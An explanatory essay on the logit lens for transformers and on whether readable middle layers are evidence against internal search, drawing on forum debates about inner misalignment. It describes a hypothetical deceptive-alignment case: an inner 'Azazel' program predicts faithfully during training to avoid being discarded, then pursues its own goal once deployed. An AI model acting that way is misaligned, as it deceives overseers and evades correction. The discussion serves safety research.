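# The logit lens and the case against internal search in transformers

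## How hidden states become predictions, and what the logit lens does

The logit lens is a technique for inspecting the middle layers of a language model. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, passes text through a stack of layers and converts the output of the last layer into a prediction of the next word. The logit lens applies that same conversion to the output of an earlier layer, such as the tenth. The result is the word the network would predict if the remaining layers did nothing. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced the technique in *interpreting GPT*, using OpenAI's model GPT-2, and reported that the predictions from the middle layers often made sense.

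In 2023 a commenter on an AI forum argued that the readable guesses from the middle layers are strong evidence that transformers do not search, meaning they do not internally generate alternatives, score them and pick one. Judging this argument requires being precise about what the lens computes and, even more, about what "search" means.

### From text to a score for every token

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-2). Models split words differently, and the splits can look odd. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026) that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2), which its layers then update. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers. In each layer, an attention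 step brings in information from earlier token positions, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately.

A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it, and this is what makes the logit lens possible. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name "residual stream" for the running total at each position, which is the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far:

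h_ℓ = h_0 + F_1 + F_2 + … + F_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ at one token position, and F_k is what layer k added. An addition stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. Each F_k is a complicated, nonlinear function of the sum before it and, through attention, of the hidden states at earlier positions.

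After the last layer, L, the network normalises the hidden state, which brings the vector to a standard size. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix W_U. This matrix has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and multiplying a row with the vector gives a single number, the token's logit. The more closely the vector points in the direction of a row, the larger the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. In symbols:

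p = softmax(W_U · norm(h_L))

A forward pass is one complete run from the input tokens to this distribution. The network computes such a distribution at every token position, but generating new text requires only the last one. A program picks a token from it, appends the token to the input and runs the network again.

The unembedding matrix W_U is meant to predict the next token, and Elhage and colleagues warn against expecting it to be the inverse of the embedding, despite its name. In their example, a transformer with no layers can at best reproduce how often one token follows another, so "Barack" yields "Obama". In GPT-2, which uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, applying the output step directly to h_0 does roughly return the input token. But when a hidden state deep in a network points along the row for "Obama", the natural reading is that "Obama" comes next.

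### The same formula at layer ℓ

Every hidden state in the residual stream has the same length, so nothing prevents anyone from putting an earlier one into the output formula. That is the whole of the logit lens:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

The logit lens needs no training and adds no parameters. Lincroft and colleagues, who built their tool for people without a technical background, describe the lens as showing what the model would output if it had to stop at a given layer.

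In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) write the final hidden state as h_ℓ plus the sum of everything the later layers add. The logit lens sets that sum to zero, which they point out is a somewhat arbitrary choice. If the later layers add roughly the same large vector on every input, the network may come to depend on that vector as a constant, and a reading that leaves it out can be nonsense even when h_ℓ holds a good prediction. Setting the sum to zero does suit some purposes. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) keeps the plain logit lens because its subject is how close each layer's state already is to one that yields the answer directly, regardless of later processing.

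The lens also depends on the assumption that the middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one, so that the direction for "Obama" at layer 20 is also the direction for "Obama" at layer 48. Two later techniques relax this assumption. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues adds a trained affine map (a matrix and a constant vector) before the output step at each layer. The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), instead inserts the average first-order effect of a change in the layer's state on the final states at the same and later positions.

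The formula includes the normalisation because training fits W_U to normalised vectors, as *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) states explicitly. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm, common in newer models, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both usually end with a learned scaling of each entry, which is trained for final hidden states. Middle states can have quite different statistics, so the final normalisation does not fit them exactly. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) acknowledges this mismatch but uses the final normalisation anyway, which seems to be the usual practice. In the original post, nostalgebraist instead took the states after normalisation but before the learned scaling, so two implementations of the logit lens can differ slightly on the same model.

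The argument above assumes that each layer normalises a copy of its input and leaves the running total unnormalised. Belrose and colleagues note that both their lens and the original mainly suit this design, which by 2023 was by far the more common among leading models. If a network instead normalises the total after each addition, the hidden state is no longer a plain sum and the argument does not hold as it stands.

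### A network with three tokens

As a toy example, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens (A, B and C), hidden states have two dimensions, and there is no normalisation. The middle state is (0.5, 0.2) and the final state is (1, 2).

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row of W_U | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Logits from the middle state | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| Probabilities from the middle state | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
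| Logits from the final state | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Probabilities from the final state | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.005 |

Each logit is computed by multiplying the row and the state entry by entry and adding the products. For C in the middle state, this gives −0.5 − 0.2 = −0.7. The probability of A is e^0.5, about 1.65, divided by the sum of the three exponentials, about 3.37, which gives about 0.49. The lens therefore gives A as the middle layer's prediction, while the network's actual prediction is B.

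The later layers added (0.5, 1.8) to the first state to produce the second. Multiplying that vector by W_U gives 0.5 for A, 1.8 for B and −2.3 for C, which are the differences between the two rows of logits in the table. The output step is called linear because additions to the hidden state become additions to the logits. This lets researchers attribute a share of a final logit to a single layer or attention head. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents this method beside the logit lens as "direct logit attribution".

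The logits are linear in the normalised state, but the probabilities are not linear in either the state or the logits, because softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The original post was therefore slightly imprecise when it described GPT's probabilistic predictions as a linear function of the final activations. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits. In the middle state, A's logit is 0.3 higher than B's, so A is e^0.3, or about 1.35, times as likely as B.

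Normalisation also breaks the linearity. In the toy network without normalisation, multiplying the middle state by ten raises the probability of A from 0.49 to 0.95. With RMSNorm, the multiplication has no effect because the division cancels it. The divisor depends on the whole state, so a layer's contribution to the final logits depends on the size of the final state. Elhage and colleagues handle this by folding normalisation into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". *CoRect* (2026), which splits the final logits into shares from every layer, has to treat the normalisation as locally linear or absorb it into the projection, and describes the result as an approximation. The nonlinearity matters little for most uses of the lens, because the divisor at any one state is the same for all tokens.

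The step from a hidden state to the lens's logits is linear, apart from the normalisation, because the person applying the lens chose a linear readout. This does not mean that the network's own computation from h_ℓ to h_L is linear, or even simple, and assuming so would weaken the argument about search.

### Measuring agreement

The formula turns any vector, even random noise, into a probability distribution. A distribution from a middle layer is therefore informative only if it resembles something, normally the network's final output. Researchers measure this resemblance in several ways.

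Top-1 agreement measures whether the lens and the final layer have the same most probable token. In the toy network they don't, since the lens has A and the final layer has B. Rank is the position of the final layer's top token in the middle layer's ordering. B comes second, which means little with only three tokens. But a middle layer of GPT-2 that ranks the eventual answer third out of 50,257 has clearly made progress towards it, and top-1 agreement would count that as a failure. For this reason nostalgebraist plotted ranks as well as top guesses.

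The third measure, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, uses the entire distribution:

KL(final ‖ middle) = Σ p_final(v) · ln( p_final(v) / p_middle(v) ), summed over all tokens v

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the middle layer gives too little probability to tokens that the final layer favours. In the example, A contributes about −0.16, B about 0.51 and C about −0.02, for a total of 0.33 nats. The unit is the nat because the formula uses the natural logarithm; with base 2 logarithms, the total is 0.47 bits. The divergence measured in the other direction, from the middle distribution to the final one, is 0.55 nats, mainly because the middle layer gives 15 percent to a token that the final layer gives almost no probability. Since KL divergence depends on the order of the distributions, it is not a distance, and a series of falling values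 does not trace a path through any space. Gurkenglas, a reader of the original post, objected on similar grounds to its picture of predictions travelling from input to output.

These measures can rank two layers in opposite orders. A middle layer that gave 98 percent to B and 1 percent to each of the others would agree with the final layer on the top token, unlike the layer in the example. Yet its KL divergence would be 0.66 nats, twice as large, because it nearly excludes A, to which the final layer still gives 27 percent. The claim that "the middle layers already agree with the output" is therefore vague without a stated measure. It is also different from the claim that the middle layers are right. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* counts how often the lens puts the correct answer first, and a layer could do well on that count in cases where the network's final output is wrong.

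High agreement, by any measure, shows that a hidden state contains information about the output. Lincroft and colleagues add that it does not show what the network uses. Later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and they may depend heavily on something that never appears among the top tokens. The original post includes a similar warning that the lens shows only some of what is going on.

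### What would count as internal search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer as a system that searches a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies) for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. Their safety concern was that training, which is itself a search through possible settings of a network's weights, might produce a network that runs its own search. That network's objective might differ from the one the developers trained it for, and it could then competently pursue the wrong goal.

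On this account, whether something searches depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, although the person who designed it did search. Similarly, a short list of rules is enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network that had learned those rules would not need to compare moves. NicholasKees and janus (2022) adopt this structural reading for transformers in *Searching for Search*, but say they are still confused after thinking about it for a while. Some confusion is probably unavoidable, since Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, and that this makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one.

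Under the narrower working definition used here, a network searches internally if it generates alternatives, scores them against a criterion and selects one, all inside the network. Scoring has to mean working out what would follow from an alternative and judging the result. On a looser reading, every language model would qualify, because the output step assigns a score to each of 50,257 tokens. An image classifier also scores every label, yet Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers are not, in general, optimizers. The output step compares one finished vector with a fixed row for each token, without evaluating what would follow from that token. A comment under the forum post *searching for searching for search* suggests that if language models search, they search over whole distributions of tokens, and that producing a single distribution requires no search.

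A network might do several things other than search that look like search from the outside. Suppose a network reads a description of a road map and must name the road to take at a junction. The choices are roads A, B and C, and only B leads to the destination, by way of a bridge. The network could reach the right answer, "B", in many ways.

The network could carry out a multi-step computation without comparing any options. For instance, it might trace the route back from the destination to the bridge, then from the bridge to road B, using each result in the next step. This would take several layers and produce intermediate results. The network could also represent a later word of its answer, such as "bridge", while producing the word before it. That would be a plan of sorts, but only one, and it may come from a learned habit. Being able to decode a future word from a hidden state is even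 weaker evidence, because the word may have no influence on the present output. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues make this distinction in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), contrasting earlier work on decoding future tokens with their own interest in whether a network relies on what it represents about the future.

Look-ahead is the concept closest to search. A network looks ahead if it represents later steps or consequences and uses them to choose its present output. For example, it represents that B leads to the bridge and the bridge to the destination, and it answers "B" because of that. To search, the network would also have to represent where A and C lead, evaluate each road, and use those evaluations to choose among them. Jenner and colleagues argue that their chess network looks ahead, but they list as a limitation that they followed a single line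 of play and did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, has since reported evidence that the network considers more than one sequence of moves. If "planning" refers to all of these at once, evidence of planning is easy to find but we learn little about search from it.

The argument from the logit lens concerns search within a single forward pass, which has a fixed number of layers. A language model that writes out its reasoning can search across hundreds or thousands of forward passes. It can list three approaches to a problem, try each and discard two, using the written text to store the alternatives between passes. This is search by any definition, and it is visible without the lens. Hubinger and colleagues observed in 2019 that a system able to save intermediate results and return to them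 gets much more time to compute than one that must finish when it gives its output. Written reasoning still depends on what happens within forward passes, because the network has to propose and judge each step there. The commenter on *searching for searching for search* makes a related point about search that outside programs organise around a model. Such search is much easier to identify than internal search, but its power is hard to gauge without understanding the model's internals.

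A single forward pass covers every token position in the input, and attention lets later positions draw on the hidden states of earlier ones. In the road example, the network could assess A, B and C each at the position where the map mentions it, and attention could then combine the assessments at the final position. This would fully count as search within a forward pass, but a logit lens applied only at the final position might show only the winner.

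## The argument that readable layers count against search

A language model that has learned to continue any text can produce the words of a helpful assistant or of Darth Vader. Some AI safety researchers therefore describe such models as simulators, which voice many characters without sharing their goals. In *Janus' Simulators*, Alexander (2023) asked whether future systems of this kind would be worrying. He pointed out that a person who had to predict a manuscript's text might phone the librarian at Oxford, whereas GPT considers no such options and only predicts. One answer he considered is that a pure simulator is harmless, and that the danger starts when further training makes it simulate an agent with bad goals.

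Adam Scherlis disagreed in *Inner Misalignment in “Simulator” LLMs* (2023), and the argument from the logit lens appeared in the comments under his post. He accepted that models can play characters but objected that the simulator itself might have a goal. He pictured training as a search through computer programs for one that predicts text well, with a preference for simple programs. Such a search could find a program that simulates a demon called Azazel, tells him he is inside a language model, shows him the text so far and outputs whatever token he chooses. Azazel wants paperclips, but during training he predicts each token as well as he can, because otherwise training would discard the program. He stops predicting faithfully once the prompts show him that the model is in real use. The program would pass every test its developers set while pursuing a goal of its own, which is a failure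 of inner alignment.

The demon was a deliberately colourful way to describe a worry that Hubinger and colleagues had already raised, that a trained network might run its own search for its own objective. Scherlis called the general problem mostly theoretical for the time being. One reader objected that simulating a genius who chooses to predict text can hardly be simpler than predicting text directly. That objection concerns which programs training is likely to find, and the logit lens seemed relevant because it gives a view of the program a trained network has learned.

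### The exchange

A commenter who broadly agreed with Scherlis proposed a different route to the same danger. Training rewards a network for specific predictions, not for having a good model of the world, and those predictions have to leave the network through a narrow channel. A strong predictor therefore has to simulate the situation behind the text, locate the fact the text needs next, and translate that fact into words. At the end of a detective story, for example, it might work out everything that happened in the house, pick out the murderer and produce the name. The commenter thought that as simulations grew more complex, locating and translating would probably come to require general intelligence or general-purpose search, a procedure that can take on many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. The commenter thought it was entirely unclear what goal such a procedure would acquire.

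The same comment gives a second reason to expect search. Advanced modelling of the world might require it, and the commenter was certain that modelling people would. If so, developers could not make a simulator safe by finding and penalising its internal search, because the simulator would lose its ability to predict people.

The commenter who replied addressed only the translation step, and saw no reason why getting logits out of the residual stream should require anything like search. The logit lens seemed to be "strong evidence against this", because intermediate hidden states are "just one linear transformation away from making predictions". The same commenter also rejected the picture of training as drawing programs at random and keeping any that predict well. Another commenter agreed and went further, calling it a kind of fallacy to think that transformers do general search internally.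 On this view, a model as a whole may output a simulation of its training text, but its parts need not simulate anything. The fear of an inner Azazel would then suit an agent trained by reinforcement to act in the world, but not a pure language model.

### The premises

The remark about the lens is a single sentence and leaves most of its steps implicit. Written out, they are roughly these:

1. When the model's own output step receives a hidden state from a middle layer, it gives a sensible distribution over the next token.
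2. Apart from normalisation and the final softmax, the output step is one multiplication by a fixed matrix.
3. Multiplying by a fixed matrix is not search.
4. So the network needs no search to turn its hidden states into logits.

The fourth line is the narrow conclusion. It is the reply's only claim, since "this" in "strong evidence against this" refers to the idea that producing logits requires search. The narrow conclusion needs no evidence for the last layer, because every transformer of this design ends in a matrix multiplication, even one with random weights. The lens contributes the first premise, that hidden states are already in a form the output step can use long before the last layer. Any translating the network does is therefore not all left to the end.

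The broad conclusion is that no search happens anywhere in the layers. It does not follow from the four lines above. It needs a further premise:

5. If a network searched in some of its layers, the output step would probably fail to give sensible predictions from the hidden states there.

The first four lines concern what someone can do with a hidden state once it exists. The fifth concerns how the network arrived at it, and many different processes could have produced a readable result. Chess programs that search millions of positions commonly display their best move so far, which is readable while the search is still running. In the road-map example, the lens might show "B" at layer 20 because the layers before it compared where A, B and C lead, or because layer 3 recognised a familiar map.

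The commenter claimed to have evidence rather than proof, so the fifth premise can be a matter of degree. Suppose someone initially thinks a network is as likely to search as not, and 90 percent of networks without search have readable middle layers. If only 10 percent of searching networks also had them, finding readable layers would lower the probability of search from 50 to 10 percent. If 60 percent did, the probability would fall only to 40 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that the strength of the evidence depends on how much less common readable layers are in searching networks. The commenter gives no estimate of how often searching networks would have them.

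A 2020 post by nostalgebraist, *interpreting GPT*, could fill this gap. It speculates that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space", converting its input into guesses about the output almost immediately and then refining each guess in light of the others. If a network did nothing else, it would have little room to work out consequences. But refining guesses this way might involve weighing alternatives, so the proposal does not rule out search.

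### The replies

The proponent of search answered that a simulation of a house and its inhabitants does not consist of token probabilities, so something in the network still has to convert one into the other. If the residual stream holds a gradually improving prediction, the conversion must happen before each layer adds its contribution. Every layer would then advance the simulation and also work out what the new state implies for the next token. The proponent therefore accepts the argument up to the narrow conclusion but rejects the fifth premise, on the grounds that the layers are readable because each one has already done the conversion.

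The next person to reply disputed the assumption that there is a simulation to translate, arguing that "simulator" describes a model's behaviour from the outside and does not imply that the network works like the simulation programs people write. They started instead from research suggesting that deep networks behave like very large collections of fairly shallow paths, and tentatively guessed that a language model might resemble a fuzzy lookup table that stores an enormous number of mostly shallow patterns about text. When the input roughly matched a pattern, the pattern would add its prediction directly to the residual stream. A pattern that responds to "Barack", for example, would add a vector pointing towards "Obama", and no later step would have to interpret it.

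This guess is backed by an argument about how much machinery the network would need, which supports the broad conclusion better than the lens does. A single layer would implement many nearly independent patterns at once. If each pattern produced its result in its own private format, every layer would need many translators. Training would have to find them all, whereas storing the predictions in the output format from the start requires much less machinery. However, the argument works only if the translation is substantial. Training shapes all the layers together, so it could also produce a simulation whose results come out in nearly the right format, or keep the simulation in one part of the hidden state and a running guess in another. The reply gives reasons to doubt that there is a large translator in every layer, but much weaker reasons to doubt that there is a modest search in a few of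 them.

By this point the two sides agreed on a fair amount about current models but disagreed about what to conclude. The proponent conceded that these models probably work in roughly this way, and had already said that their architecture seemed to make it impossible to run a general-purpose search at the translation step. The person who had offered the lookup-table guess also thought transformers were poorly suited to what people usually mean by general-purpose search.

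The proponent of general-purpose search saw transformers' apparent weakness at it as a limit of the architecture. On this view, transformers would probably never reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) at any size, or run the detailed simulations that some people hoped would speed up alignment research. Architectures that could do these things would also support search, and would bring the danger of inner misalignment. The other side reasoned from the success of transformers, which had been the leading architecture for over five years, almost unchanged, although a great many people had tried to improve on them. If transformers are bad at general-purpose search, this side argued, then such search is probably less important for powerful cognition than its proponents believe.

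Both inferences start from a belief about what the architecture can compute and don't use the logit lens. If transformers could not search at all, readable layers would not be needed to show that a particular transformer doesn't search. The lens matters more if some kinds of search do fit into a forward pass. The proponent allowed for an intermediate case, in which the shallow patterns include planning heuristics general enough to reach new conclusions over many steps, though probably very inefficiently. The lens argument does not apply to those steps if they run through text that the model writes.

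### What people expected search to look like

How plausible the fifth premise is depends on the kind of search. NicholasKees and janus had discussed this in November 2022, shortly before the exchange, starting with textbook procedures. Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use, samples possible continuations of a game and samples the promising ones more often. A*, a route-finding method, explores paths in an order that depends on the estimated distance remaining. Both use their evaluations of earlier candidates to decide what to try next. But people rarely search this way, and NicholasKees and janus doubted that a trained network would either.

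They measure the work of a search in bits. Finding one solution among 2^N candidates takes N bits, so picking one token from GPT-2's vocabulary takes about 15.6. The measure applies to any process that narrows possibilities, including a lookup table, so it cannot identify search by itself. It is still a reason to ask where the narrowing comes from, and much of it can happen before anything like a comparison of candidates.

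Compression and constraints can both simplify a search. Chess masters remember positions by grouping pieces into familiar structures, and they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Concepts such as a pin, where a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it, leave out details that seldom matter. Constraints reduce the number of options. If a player has 30 legal moves and only three of them answer a threat to the queen, noticing the threat reduces the choice from 4.9 bits to 1.6 before the player evaluates any move. A search through threats might never list complete moves, and NicholasKees and janus warn that an investigator who looks only for candidate solutions could miss it.

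The logit lens always gives its readings in tokens. If a language model searched over threats, or over compressed concepts with no names, its candidates might never appear as competing tokens. The lens could show one steadily improving guess at the next word while the model compared candidates that the lens does not display. If so, the fifth premise would be false, but through the lens the layers would look the same as those of a network that only refines its first idea.

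NicholasKees and janus were most concerned with general-purpose search, which has to accept a new problem while it runs, simplify it and break it into smaller ones. Its target must therefore be an input rather than a fixed part of the procedure, as in A*, which takes a destination as input and can find routes to different towns. They call this retargetability, and suggest looking for a part of the network that searches and a separate part that supplies the target. Even a network trained for a single purpose might develop this division, because subproblems have their own targets.

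They also gave reasons to expect search in transformers and reasons to doubt it. Search can replace a lot of memory: a short program that examines the consequences of chess moves might recommend the same openings as a thick book. But search takes computation, and the number of layers strictly limits how many sequential steps a forward pass can take. Layers also do not share weights, so a network must learn an evaluation twice to use it at two depths. If one round of proposing and scoring took four layers, the 48 layers of the largest GPT-2 would allow at most twelve sequential rounds, each with its own learned copy of the procedure. The limit is less severe for alternatives the network can assess in parallel, because each layer uses the same weights at every token position.

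A few months before the logit lens was used as evidence against search in 2023, NicholasKees and janus drew a different lesson from it. To them, it appears to show that transformers find candidate solutions in early layers and then refine them. They take this as a hint that any search algorithms in transformers would stay close to the space of possible answers. For example, a network might use an early guess to discover a constraint, use the constraint to improve the guess, and repeat. They also allow that transformers might use only a giant bag of heuristics, and they think that only interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of networks, can decide between the two.

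An experiment to test whether a network proposes candidates can detect them only if they are in a format that the chosen method can read. If the method finds none, the network may still be proposing candidates in another format.

### Why inner alignment depends on it

If a network contains a general-purpose search with a separate target, the same search would work just as well with a different goal. Training checks only the outputs, and a search aimed at making paperclips would produce the same outputs during training as one aimed at accurate prediction, for as long as predicting accurately helped it make paperclips. Some researchers therefore hoped to locate the search process directly and then determine its goal, as Rubi Hudson explains in *searching for searching for search*. By the time the post came out in February 2024, Hudson had become less hopeful, and its main message is that the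 project is "conceptually fraught" and may not be worth pursuing.

If a network is instead a large collection of shallow patterns, it has no obvious place for an Azazel. But search and a dangerous goal are separate matters. A network might search for the best move in a chess game only because it is predicting what a strong player would do, and a collection of heuristics could consistently lead to a bad outcome without ever comparing plans. Another commenter under Scherlis's post was more than 90 percent confident that training tends to produce internal optimisation in some weak sense, and 75 percent confident that it does not tend to produce goal-directed optimisers in GPT-like models without further fine-tuning. The broad conclusion would rule out one important way for a model to have a goal of its own within a single forward pass. The wider argument about hidden goals continued in *Deceptive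 Alignment and Homuncularity*, a dialogue from the end of 2023 prompted by a complaint that the case for deceptive models rests on flimsy arguments.

The narrow conclusion does not provide that reassurance. If training had produced Scherlis's program and it ran in the first third of the layers, Azazel would settle on an accurate prediction of the next token to survive training, and the network would write this prediction into the residual stream. After that, the logit lens would show a sensible guess at every layer, one linear transformation away from the output.

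## What mathematics and constructed examples can settle

Scherlis's imaginary program searches early, and the layers after the search are readable, so readable layers don't rule out search in every design. But the program is contrived, and one exotic exception does little to weaken an argument meant only as evidence. Algebra and a few small hand-built networks can show how much of the argument holds for every transformer and how much depends on what training produces.

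### What the lens leaves out

The final hidden state is h_ℓ plus the additions of the later layers, which the logit lens leaves out. Ignoring normalisation for the moment, the error of the lens at layer ℓ is:

final logits − lens logits = W_U · (F_{ℓ+1} + … + F_L)

The logit lens's error is exactly what the layers it skips contribute to the logits. This holds for every network with residual connections, including networks with random weights and networks that search.

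With RMSNorm, the network divides the middle state and the final state by different numbers, so the error also contains a rescaled copy of the lens logits. Rescaling makes a distribution sharper or flatter but never reorders the tokens, so if the top token changes between layer ℓ and the output, the omitted additions changed it.

By the same equation, if the omitted additions change no logit by more than 0.1, no token's probability changes by more than a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22. So where the lens has nearly converged, the later layers have little combined effect on the prediction, though their separate effects may be large and cancel out. More importantly for the argument about search, the equation constrains only the layers after ℓ. If the readings stop changing at layer 20 of 48, the last 28 layers had little combined effect, but the first 20 could have reached the answer by any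 method, including search.

### Any vector gives a reading

Suppose a random number generator produces the vector (−1.3, 0.7). In the three-token network from the first section, the lens turns it into probabilities of 0.07 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.44 for C. The top token, B, happens to match the network's final answer. Such coincidences are common with three tokens but rare with 50,257, so repeated agreement with the final distribution is informative.

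The lens also loses less information than its short lists of top tokens suggest. The unembedding matrix has far more rows than columns. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) gives its size as 201,088 by 2,880 in GPT-OSS-120B, 256,000 by 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, and 151,936 by 1,536 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Such a matrix can have full column rank, which means that no two different vectors produce the same logits. A random matrix of this shape almost certainly has full column rank, though a trained one would need checking. If it does, the complete list of logits determines the normalised state. The lens still loses the length of the original state, because RMSNorm discards it, as Miyashita points out.

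The three-token network is small enough to do this by hand. Before rounding, the logarithms of the middle layer's probabilities are −0.71, −1.01 and −1.91. The logits in this network always sum to zero, so subtracting the average of −1.21 restores them: 0.5, 0.2 and −0.7. The first two are the hidden state. (In general, softmax removes any amount shared by all the logits, so recovering a state from probabilities also requires that no state raises every logit equally.)

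If a network stores the scores of rejected alternatives in its hidden state, those scores affect the full list of logits, but someone who looks only at the ten most probable tokens may see no trace of them. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured something similar in three models that take both images and text. They asked the models whether an image contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere, and trained simple classifiers to recover other facts about the image. From the residual stream, the classifiers recovered nearly every attribute with almost perfect accuracy, including the colours of background objects that the question never mentioned. The logits for "Yes" and "No" mostly held information that could change the answer, such as how much noise the image contained. When the researchers included more of the top logits, the classifiers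 could also recover other facts, such as the sphere's size and material. The researchers stress that a classifier can recover information from a state even if the model doesn't use it.

Invertibility applies to one token position at a time. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", and the second "plasma" ranked poorly until the last few layers. The network must have kept enough information about the word to copy it, but apparently retrieved it only in those layers. Until then, the information could have been at the position of the first "plasma", where no lens applied to the later position would detect it.

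### Why the layers might share coordinates

If any vector gives a reading, we need to explain why the readings from trained networks so often make sense. *interpreting GPT* describes a network that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the vector it receives. The rotations lose no information, but the unembedding matrix no longer gives sensible readings of the middle states. The post offers two reasons why training does not produce such a network.

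The first reason is the residual connection. A layer that adds nothing leaves the vector and its coordinates unchanged, while a layer that rotates the state has to cancel the old vector and write a new one. Turning a vector through 60 degrees takes an addition as long as the vector itself. This reason does not depend on attention, and *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) accordingly applies both lenses to two recurrent architectures, which process text one token after another but also build up their states by residual additions.

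The second reason is weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights during training. Suppose a computation needs a total change of size 10, and the change each layer makes equals a single weight. If one layer makes the whole change, the penalty is 100. If ten layers each make a change of size 1, the total penalty is 10. Training should therefore favour many small steps. *Deep Residual Networks Learn the Geodesic Curve in the Wasserstein Space* (2021) derives a formal version, in which weight decay biases residual networks towards paths with little total squared movement between input and output. Networks without skip connections lack this bias in its direct form, because setting their weights to zero sends every input to zero, which is a large movement.

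The strength of this pressure in a transformer depends on how the weights enter the update. An MLP applies two matrices in turn, so the size of its output depends on a product of weights. If a change of 10 comes from multiplying two weights of √10, the penalty is 20. Ten changes of size 1, each from two weights of 1, also give a total penalty of 20, so splitting the change no longer reduces the penalty. This calculation is crude, but it suggests that the residual connection is the more robust of the two explanations.

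Neither explanation predicted everything in GPT-2. Nostalgebraist expected that small steps in fixed coordinates would make the early layers resemble the input, the late layers resemble the output, and the middle layers change gradually from one to the other. Instead, the resemblance to the input dropped sharply after the first layer. The drop was smaller but still present when he measured divergence from the input rather than from the output.

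Recent measurements agree that neighbouring layers have similar states. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) finds them similar enough in eight trained models to treat the passage through the layers as almost continuous. Some of this similarity comes from adding up many updates, even unrelated ones. If a network adds 24 vectors of equal length, each at right angles to all the others, adding a 25th leaves a sum whose cosine similarity with the previous one is 0.98. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) used artificial updates of this kind as a control and found that accumulation alone can make the states look alike. Real updates were also correlated, so both effects are present. The average update was 0.54 times as long as the state in a 12-layer model and 0.18 times as long in a 64-layer model. An update of relative size 0.18 can turn the state by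 about 10 degrees at most. But 64 turns of 10 degrees are enough to reverse a vector, so small steps do not guarantee that layer 5 and layer 60 use the same coordinates.

### Refinement as a theory

A shared basis makes a middle state readable in principle. It does not explain why the readings should get better from layer to layer, which is the subject of Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*. They worked on residual networks that classify images. Let loss(h) be the error that results from applying the network's final classifier directly to a state h. For a language model this would be the negative logarithm of the probability that the logit lens gives to the correct token. Let g be the gradient of that loss, the direction in which it rises fastest. If each layer's addition is small, then

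loss(h_L) ≈ loss(h_ℓ) + F_{ℓ+1} · g_ℓ + … + F_L · g_{L−1}

Training can lower the left side by making the products on the right negative. Each layer then moves the state somewhat downhill, like a step of gradient descent on the prediction itself.

Suppose B is the correct token in the three-token network. The gradient at the middle state is (0.34, −0.78), and the later layers add (0.5, 1.8), so the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 1.24. It actually falls by 0.70, because the addition is too large for the approximation to be accurate. With an addition a tenth as long, the formula predicts a fall of 0.124 and the true fall is 0.116.

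The derivation shows that training encourages each layer to lower the loss, but it doesn't guarantee that every layer will. The final loss depends only on the sum of the layers' updates, so one layer may raise the loss if later layers lower it by more. In their experiments on small colour images, Jastrzębski and colleagues nevertheless found that the blocks on average changed the state in a direction that lowers the loss, the later ones most clearly. Accuracy also rose gradually when they attached the classifier after successive blocks. The last blocks mainly corrected images that the network had narrowly misclassified. In two of the four designs, the first blocks changed the state by up to twice its length, and removing them ruined the predictions. The paper therefore describes early blocks as learning representations and later ones as refining them, and doesn't present refinement as an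 account of the whole network.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the test on Pythia 6.9B, a language model from 2023. In every layer, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95 percent of the time, and nearly always far below what random vectors would give. However, its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, which means that at most a quarter of one percent of an update's squared length lay along the gradient. The rest was at right angles to it. The theory of refinement does not cover this remainder, which may serve later tokens, supply features that later layers need, or hold the intermediate results of a search.

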